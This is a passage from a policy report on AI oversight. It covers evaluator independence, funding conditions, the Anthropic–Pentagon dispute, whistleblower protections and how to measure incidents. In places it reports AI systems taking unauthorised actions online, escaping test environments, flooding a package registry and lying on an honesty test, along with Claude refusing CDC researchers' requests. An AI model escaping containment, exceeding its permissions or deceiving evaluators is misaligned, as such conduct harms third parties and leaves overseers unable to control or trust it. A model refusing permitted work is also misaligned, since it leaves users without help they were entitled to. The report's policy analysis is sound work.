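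The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. The group was protecting its members from regulation, but the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and others, also argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. There are so few experts that independence rules could noticeably shrink the pool. Dean Ball, who advised on the report and had proposed licensed private bodies to oversee AI developers, now works for OpenAI. Barring auditors from joining a client for 12 months makes them less likely to flatter a future employer, but it may also lead some good researchers to skip auditing and join the developer at once.

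A legislature could make evaluators more independent of developers as the number of evaluators grows. At first, a developer could propose an evaluator from a licensed list, but the state could refuse the choice and would have to consent to any dismissal. Evaluators would send their full findings to the regulator, which would decide disputes over redactions. A second evaluator could re-check a random sample of the factual claims. Once there were enough licensed evaluators, the state could assign them for two or three years at a time and pay them a fixed rate from a compulsory fee on developers. Apollo adds in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. A regulator could increase that influence by requiring the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before continuing the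 training or release concerned.

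## Attaching conditions to public money

A government without a law requiring AI developers to accept inspectors can still make inspection a term of its contracts. Procurement rules specify what a product must do or how suppliers must make it, and grant conditions specify what a state, university or company must do to receive the money. Research budgets and subsidised computing influence which projects go ahead, and a tax credit makes a chosen activity cheaper. Because recipients can refuse them, these measures often meet less resistance than a mandate.

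### When a condition works

A condition works best when the recipient needs the money, the funder can check compliance, and rivals face the same terms. Suppose a grant is worth $10 million to a company and its safety condition costs $4 million to meet. If the funder has a 20% chance of catching a violation and taking back the whole grant, cheating costs the company $2 million on average, so it takes the money and skips the precautions. At a 50% chance, cheating costs $5 million on average, so the company complies. But if complying also means losing more than $6 million of business to rivals, the company is better off refusing the grant than complying.

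The federal funding condition on states' drinking ages met all three tests. In 1984, when 23 states had a minimum age of 21, Congress told states to stop sales of alcohol to people under 21 or lose 5% of certain federal highway funds in the first year and 10% after that. By 1988 all 50 states had a minimum age of 21. Anyone could check compliance by reading a state's law, and because neighbouring states faced the same condition, teenagers had less reason to drive across a border to drink.

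South Dakota challenged the condition and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. The money at stake was less than half of 1% of the state's budget, and the Court regarded this as mild encouragement. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, worth more than 10% of a state's budget, for refusing to expand that health programme. The money tied to a condition therefore has to be enough to persuade states, but not so much that they have no real choice.

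The effect on road deaths is less certain than the effect on the law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration credits the higher drinking age with saving hundreds of lives a year. But Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum found in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009) that the benefit came mainly from states that had raised the age before Congress pressed them to. States that acted only for the money may have enforced the law less strictly. A developer that adopts a safety procedure to win a contract might likewise follow it less carefully.

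Conditions lose their force when the recipient can do without the money. In November 2026, SpaceX gave up about $738 million in federal broadband grants, partly because it did not want to accept states' financial reporting requirements and default penalties, according to *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost* (Neenan, 2026). SpaceX offered to serve the same places at no cost, which would keep federal money from going to its competitors there. The federal agency agreed to drop the financial terms but kept performance tests and minimum service requirements, which it could still insist on because SpaceX wanted to stay in the programme.

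Research-safety rules have a similar gap. Since 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has set safety guidelines for work on engineered DNA, and institutions that receive NIH money for such research must follow them. A private laboratory with no NIH funding can ignore them unless another rule applies. Even at a university that takes federal money, some rules cover only federally funded projects. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined parts of two coronavirus strains. When the NIH asked why nobody had consulted it beforehand, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

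Frontier developers resemble the private laboratory because investors and customers pay for most of their work. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Universities and start-ups might accept safety conditions in return for time on it. Anthropic would not need to, because it has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

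A buyer can also use its contracts to reward less caution. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

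Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. The restrictions were only a contractual promise. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude.

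The department mainly argued that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle and that people might die as a result. They pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

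Those two incidents are weak evidence of what Claude would do in a battle. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Dario Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. But the general worry is reasonable, because a commander can't safely rely on a tool whose maker might dispute its use at a critical moment.

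The department could have bought from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Instead, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he said, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

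The wider ban was a much greater threat to Anthropic than the loss of the contract. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.15% of the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic feared that the ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

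| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can pose a risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the department acted, according to the court** | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

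In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the only written justification was a four-page memorandum. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The day after Hegseth's decision, his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the department could choose its suppliers but could not punish one for its public views.

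The D.C. Circuit needed only to find the department's judgment reasonable, and the law did not require bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

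Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but the California injunction blocks the broader ban. Michael said on 20 November that the company was still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a longer list than the two uses in Lin's account.

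OpenAI's contracts with the department similarly bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So a supplier could apparently keep some limits, although their exact wording and who interprets it may matter a great deal.

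An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces fight, and Anthropic's judgment about the two uses could be wrong. But the size of the penalty affects what other developers will admit about their models. If a developer thinks refusing a contract term carries a 10% chance of a ban costing $3 billion, its expected loss is $300 million, three times the yearly value of a contract like Anthropic's. A developer with doubts about a military use would then have good reason to hide them. Congress could reduce this incentive by limiting the penalty for refusing a term to the loss of the contract, and by requiring evidence of sabotage or concealment for any wider penalty.

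### Broadband money and state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to use grants to discourage states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have made some broadband money conditional on a pause in state AI regulation. In December Trump revived the idea by executive order, telling the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allowed, for broadband funds left over after construction costs. The stated reason was that conflicting state rules would hold back AI applications that depend on fast networks.

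About $21 billion of the $42.45 billion programme remained in September 2026, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). But the responsible agency had still not explained how states could use the money for anything except construction. Its head had promised in June to provide guidance that summer, according to *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (Roll Call, 2026). States could hardly tell what they would lose by regulating AI, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the executive order.

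The legal basis is also weaker than it was for the drinking age. The Supreme Court requires a grant condition to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. Safer roads are an obvious purpose of highway funding, but the link between broadband and AI safety law is easier to dispute. Congress wrote the drinking-age condition itself, while it created the broadband programme in 2021 without any condition about AI.

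California's response to a different condition, on federal broadband grants, suggests what might happen. The grant terms restrict states from enforcing certain laws on prices and net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic) against companies that receive the money. Consumer groups urged Governor Newsom to turn down $1.42 billion unless federal officials removed the term (Keith (2026), in *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). The grant is less than half of 1% of a year's state spending, about the same share as South Dakota risked. California accepted the money in November but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules (Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). If a state takes the money but disputes the condition, the federal government has to decide whether to go to court or withhold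 payment.

### Rewards for safety

Arbel would use public money to encourage caution instead. The main model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for testing medicines for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of capital, so the credit was meant to change which projects they funded next. Arbel thinks AI developers need the same push, and points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it only 1% to 2%. Hundreds of medicines for rare diseases followed the 1983 Act, but the Act also gave each one seven years without direct competition, so the tax credit was not solely responsible for them.

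A tax credit can pay for work that companies would do anyway. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra research. If the credit applied only to spending above the previous level, the same increase would cost the government $2 million.

Arbel also suggests a credit for customers, such as 10% off the cost of using a certified model. The credit would also cover foreign developers' models, so more of a developer's rivals would face the same condition. Another proposal would give developers with good safety records priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data. A weakness, as the Anthropic dispute shows, is that the officials who award the preference could decide that a developer's limits make it a worse supplier. Legislators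 could write the criteria into law and let an independent body apply them.

Public recognition costs less. Arbel cites a US workplace-safety programme whose members display a flag and have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But workplaces have to be unusually safe to join, so the figure doesn't show that membership prevents injuries.

### Who decides which risks to study

Governments can also pay for safety research and testing directly, but their budgets are tiny compared with the industry's. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much for computing in less than two and a half hours. The UK AI Security Institute's budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million, which is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX in a day.

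A testing institute can spend less than a developer because it doesn't have to train frontier models. The British institute's budget was enough for it to catch Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the live internet. But like other evaluators, it depends on developers for access and competes with them for staff. Outsiders also can't easily compare public and private spending on safety research, because developers generally don't publish theirs.

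The funder's choice of topics matters more when the budget is small. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A month later, Wired reported that the US government had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Researchers who relied on government support now had a reason to study different risks, even though the risks had not changed.

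Private funders have similar influence. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research and listed 21 areas it wanted to support. Developers also contribute to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK institute. Their money pays for work that might not otherwise happen, but a fund that depends on them may be slow to support research that would embarrass them.

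*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of NIH grants for particular topics, found that it took a substantial amount of money to move scientists even to slightly different work. A government that ignores a risk for several years therefore can't expect to find experts on it as soon as an accident happens. It could keep some expertise available by reserving part of its research budget for risks outside its current priorities and letting a panel with no ties to developers choose the projects.

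## Protecting and rewarding employees who report

Public money can help train experts, but the people who know most about a developer's failures already work for it. Some of OpenAI's staff, for example, saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A *whistleblower* is an employee who reports a danger or wrongdoing, especially to someone outside the company. Reporting can have serious consequences for the employee, and the law can change most of them.

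### What an employee stands to lose

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In July 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs*.

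Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that reporting a danger would mean being fired and losing $2 million in pay and equity. There is a 30% chance that someone would act on the report, and the engineer would pay $300,000 to see the danger fixed. Reporting therefore has an expected cost of $800,000 and an expected benefit of $90,000, so the engineer keeps quiet.

| What the engineer weighs | Rule that changes it | Weak point |
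|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation | A ban, with penalties | The employer can give another reason for the dismissal |
| Chance of being identified | An anonymous channel | Few people may know the facts in the report |
| Chance of compensation | Making the employer prove its reason | A lawsuit can take years |
| Whether the protection applies | Definitions of who can report, and what | Vague wording leaves employees guessing |
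| Chance that someone acts | A recipient with expertise and power | Governments have few AI experts |
| Money gained | A cash award | The award usually comes out of a penalty |

If an anonymous channel reduced the chance of retaliation to 10%, and a court would restore 60% of the loss, the expected cost would fall to $80,000 and the engineer would report. But vague definitions can undo the effect of generous remedies, because an engineer who was only 50% sure of qualifying for compensation would expect to lose $140,000 and would stay silent.

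A 15% chance of a $5 million award would be worth $750,000, enough to persuade the engineer without any of these protections.

### What awards have achieved

The SEC has run an award programme since 2011. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

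In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the programme prevented fraud. At some companies, employees could already claim awards under state laws because state pension funds owned shares in the company. Berger and Lee used these companies as a comparison group and found that the SEC programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at companies where awards were new. These figures don't include undetected fraud, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

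The False Claims Act, passed in 1863, lets people sue on the government's behalf when a company defrauds it, and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Whistleblowers filed 979 such suits in the 2024 fiscal year, and their cases brought in more than $2.4 billion.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, uses this law to study how money affects whistleblowing. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where awards are common because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so awards may not explain the whole gap.

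### Whether protection works without money

Dyck and his co-authors also found that in 82% of the cases in which they could name the employee who came forward, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees of listed companies who report fraud, but employees rarely won cases under it in the early years. The law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of decisions in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). He found that 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed won at the next. Officials rejected many claims because the employee, the employer or the subject of the report fell outside the law's definitions. Some of the claims may also have been weak.

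A better test is whether employees report more when being fired would cost them less. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared workplaces as American states raised their unemployment benefits at different times. When benefits rose, employees made more safety complaints to the federal workplace-safety regulator, which suggests that fear of losing income keeps people quiet. Ordinary unemployment pay would hardly matter to an AI researcher with $2 million at stake, but a fund that paid a whistleblower's salary and legal fees during a dispute might.

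### False and opportunistic reports

Awards could attract people who exaggerate or invent a danger. A few people can also easily inflate the number of tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. But an agency can usually recognise and set aside repeated submissions from the same person.

The evidence from lawsuits is more reassuring. Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that awards led to more frivolous suits. Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos reached a similar conclusion in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), which used differences in how favourably federal appeals courts treated whistleblowers. Where financial incentives were stronger, people filed more False Claims Act suits, and a larger share of them settled. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly baseless. But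 a lawsuit takes time and a lawyer's help, which discourages weak claims more than an online form does.

Protection can attract false reports even without awards, because a poor performer may claim to be a whistleblower to avoid dismissal. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). When participants could get protection by stating a belief, they made more true reports but also more false ones, and those playing prosecutors became less willing to investigate. Requiring hard evidence reduced the problem, but this is harder to do in AI, where the evidence of a danger may be ambiguous and the company may hold most of it.

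Extra reports are worth having if they prevent more harm than they cost to check. Suppose an award brings in ten more sound reports a year and 80 more unfounded ones, and each costs $50,000 to check. Checking all 90 would cost $4.5 million, so each sound report would have to prevent more than $450,000 of harm on average. A sound report about a danger like the attack on Hugging Face would probably prevent more than that.

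### What California protects

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger when no law has been broken. The danger must also meet the law's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

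Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. It is also unclear which employees the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

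Employees who do qualify can sue and ask a court for an emergency order, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The California Legislature also let courts award legal fees to employees who win. These lawsuits deter retaliation more than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000.

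Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for those whom a report accuses. This could prevent managers from toning down a warning before directors and officers see it. But the law doesn't expressly bar a company from trying to identify who sent a report, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem.

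The law protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not explicitly protect those who tell the public. One reason for caution is that a public warning might reveal a weakness that attackers could use. The European Union's whistleblower directive offers a compromise for breaches of EU law by protecting people who go public if officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

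In November 2026 Newsom's experts recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. Covering former employees would help people like Kokotajlo, whose equity was at risk when he left. Covering contractors would help staff at firms like Irregular only if the wording included a contractor's own employees as well as individuals the developer hires directly.

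### The dismissals at OpenAI

NPR reported California's claim that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. The claim is unproven, and it may do little to clarify whistleblower law because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance instead.

In October, three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). In January, the company had also dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denied any connection, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in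 such cases.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but the October dispute shows a problem that a ban on retaliation doesn't solve. An employee often needs confidential documents to be believed, and taking them gives the employer a lawful-sounding reason for dismissal. A legislature could reduce the problem by specifying which records an employee may give to a regulator and requiring the regulator to keep them secret. Companies could still dismiss someone who passed the same records to a competitor.

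### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A company that punished a worker for reporting would have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Double wages might still not cover the losses of staff paid largely in shares.

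The bill has wide support but has made little progress. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Under a House draft in June, whistleblower protections would have come with a three-year ban on state laws about model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

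Grassley's bill offers no cash awards. Copying the SEC's formula would not help much in California, because 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is only $300,000. With a 15% chance of payment, that is worth $45,000 to the engineer in the earlier example, but the engineer would need more than $710,000. An AI award would need larger penalties or a separate fund, perhaps financed by a compulsory fee on developers.

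### An engineer who sees a near miss

Suppose an engineer in California maintains the computers that an AI developer uses to test its models. One night an AI agent leaves its test environment and finds working passwords for a hospital's network. A colleague cuts the connection before the agent uses them. Nobody is hurt, the developer has broken no law, and it has no duty to report the event. Managers restart the test the next morning with the same settings. The engineer thinks another escape could kill a dozen patients and wants to tell the attorney general.

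| Rule | Does it protect the report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | No | It covers only suspected violations of law |
| SB 53, violations | No | The developer has complied with the law |
| SB 53, catastrophic dangers | Probably not | The engineer may not be a covered employee, and a dozen deaths is too few |
| California's November 2026 proposal | Probably not | It adds contractors and former employees, but the harm is still too small |
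| New York's general whistleblower law | No, but it probably would for an engineer in New York | It covers substantial and specific dangers to the public |
| The federal bill | Probably, if Congress passes it | The developer arguably failed to respond to a specific danger |
| SEC and False Claims Act awards | No | There is no fraud and no penalty to share |

Small changes to the story would change these answers. If the developer's published framework promised to stop a test after an escape, restarting the test would violate SB 53, and any employee could safely report it. Staff are therefore better protected when the framework is detailed, which gives developers a reason to keep it vague. If the developer had misled investors about its controls, the engineer could report this to the SEC and might receive an award.

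The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries also rewards exaggeration. An engineer who honestly predicts a dozen deaths gets no protection, while a member of the safety team who predicts 60 may get it if the estimate is reasonable. California could fix this by protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger to the public. Grassley's bill uses that standard, and federal law has applied it to government employees for decades. The change would probably bring in more mistaken reports, but officials could check them confidentially, which would harm the developer much less than a public accusation.

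## Checking whether attention has moved

Better protection for whistleblowers should bring in more reports, but the law's designers still have to find out whether developers behave differently. A company can satisfy a legal duty by hiring lawyers to fill in the forms while its engineers carry on as before. Separating three kinds of evidence helps to tell the difference. *Compliance* means the documents a company files or publishes. *Attention* shows in the staff, computing power and senior managers' time that the company gives to a risk, and in the launches it delays because of it. *Outcomes* are the incidents, which should become rarer or milder if the law works.

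| Layer | What outsiders can see today | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Safety frameworks and the reports published with new models | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries sent to the state |
| Attention | Announced delays, job advertisements and evaluators' published reports | Most spending on safety, and what senior managers discuss |
| Outcomes | Incidents that companies, victims or journalists make public | Incidents nobody noticed, and how many test runs could have gone wrong |

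### Why paperwork is weak evidence

The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?* To see whether such warnings matched events, they compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved before and after each one. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. It added the risk afterwards in only 5% of cases.

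The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to independent news media. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so these gaps don't show that any company broke the law. They do suggest that what companies disclose depends on their own exposure to a risk.

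More disclosure can be less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' cybersecurity warnings were once associated with later breaches. The link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

Claims about attention need figures to support them. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, but the share of its resources going to that work could still be falling. If a developer raised its safety computing from 100 units to 150 while its total grew from 1,000 to 3,000, the share would drop from 10% to 5%. An evaluator should ask for both the safety figure and the total, and for the same figures on other risks, because a company may have moved people from one risk to another.

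### Why more reports may be good news

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a count of incidents depends on how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much they use AI, and how often that use does harm. Suppose a developer's agents escape 100 times in one year and its monitoring catches 20% of the escapes. The next year, the developer improves its test environments and monitoring, so there are 60 escapes and it catches 80% of them. Its reports rise from 20 to 48, although escapes have fallen by 40%.

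Trout and colleagues describe the same bias in companies' own figures, which rise when a company spends more on detection. Changes in disclosure policy have a similar effect. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI's published count of incidents should therefore rise even if its agents behave no worse.

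The most important correction is for *exposure*, the number of chances for something to go wrong. Ten escapes in 1 million test runs is twice the rate of 15 escapes in 3 million. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also adjusts for media attention, using Google search trends, and for reporting delays. Developers have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, so the most recent months tend to look safer than they were.

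An evaluator can also track who noticed each incident first and how long that took. A developer that had started to pay attention would find more of its own incidents and find them sooner. These changes are harder to confuse with a rise in danger than an increase in total incidents is.

### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Two incomplete lists can give an idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a company logs 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The company caught half of the incidents that outsiders found. If it caught half of all incidents too, the total is:

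40 × 20 / 10 = 80

Together the lists contain 50 different incidents, so the estimate implies another 30 went unrecorded. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 50 to 100.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That assumption fails when some incidents are easier to notice than others. If an agent crashes a public website, the incident will probably be on both lists, but if it quietly copies a password, the incident may be on neither. The overlap then makes the company's monitoring look better than it is, and the estimated total number of incidents is too low.

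For example, suppose there were really 100 incidents, 16 conspicuous and 84 quiet. The company catches three-quarters of the conspicuous incidents and a third of the quiet ones, or 12 + 28 = 40. Outsiders catch half of the conspicuous incidents and a seventh of the quiet ones, or 8 + 12 = 20. If the two sides search independently, 6 conspicuous and 4 quiet incidents are on both lists. The formula still gives 80, which is 20 too few.

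Other errors push the estimate up. Outsiders can't see an escape that stays inside the company's systems, and the company may not see damage that only the victim can detect, so the lists may overlap too little. The evaluator may also miss that two records describe the same event. Two such misses would reduce the overlap to 8 and raise the estimate to 100.

The lists also have to come from separate searches. If outsiders learn of an incident from the company's announcement, it belongs only on the company's list. Some of the 2026 breakouts would qualify for the outsiders' list, since Reuters reports that independent researchers discovered them before the developers disclosed them. California accepts reports from both developers and the public, so it could build both lists, but only if it widened its definition of an incident enough to receive more than a few reports.

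### Spotting false or flattering figures

De Marchi and Hamilton's study of the Toxics Release Inventory compared factories' reports with air monitor readings and also checked the reports against *Benford's law*. According to this law, in many sets of numbers that range widely in size, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Figures that people invent or guess often don't fit this pattern. The factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it.

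A poor fit can come from careless estimates as well as from lying, so a regulator can use it to decide where to inspect but not to prove fraud. The test also needs more numbers than a handful of AI developers will produce. Independent measurement is more promising. An inspector could compare a developer's incident log with the server records of victims, cloud providers and software libraries such as RubyGems, which OpenAI's agents flooded with packages in May.

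Results that fall just inside a limit should also be checked, as they were in Gujarat's pollution audits. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One score just under the limit doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because xAI may have made the model more honest. An evaluator could check by testing the model's honesty with questions that xAI had not seen.

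The general problem is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it (*Goodhart's law*). Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could have forced a slowdown. He didn't think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but a regulator that rewarded developers for low risk ratings would add to the pressure. Regulators would do better to use several measures, change some without notice, and re-check a random sample of the underlying records.

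A company can also meet its commitments by weakening them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. For about half of those, they named the general subject but not what had changed. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

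Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped that number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Language models did much of the coding for Zhu, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction. The proposed remedy would require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would take little work.

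### Finding a fair comparison

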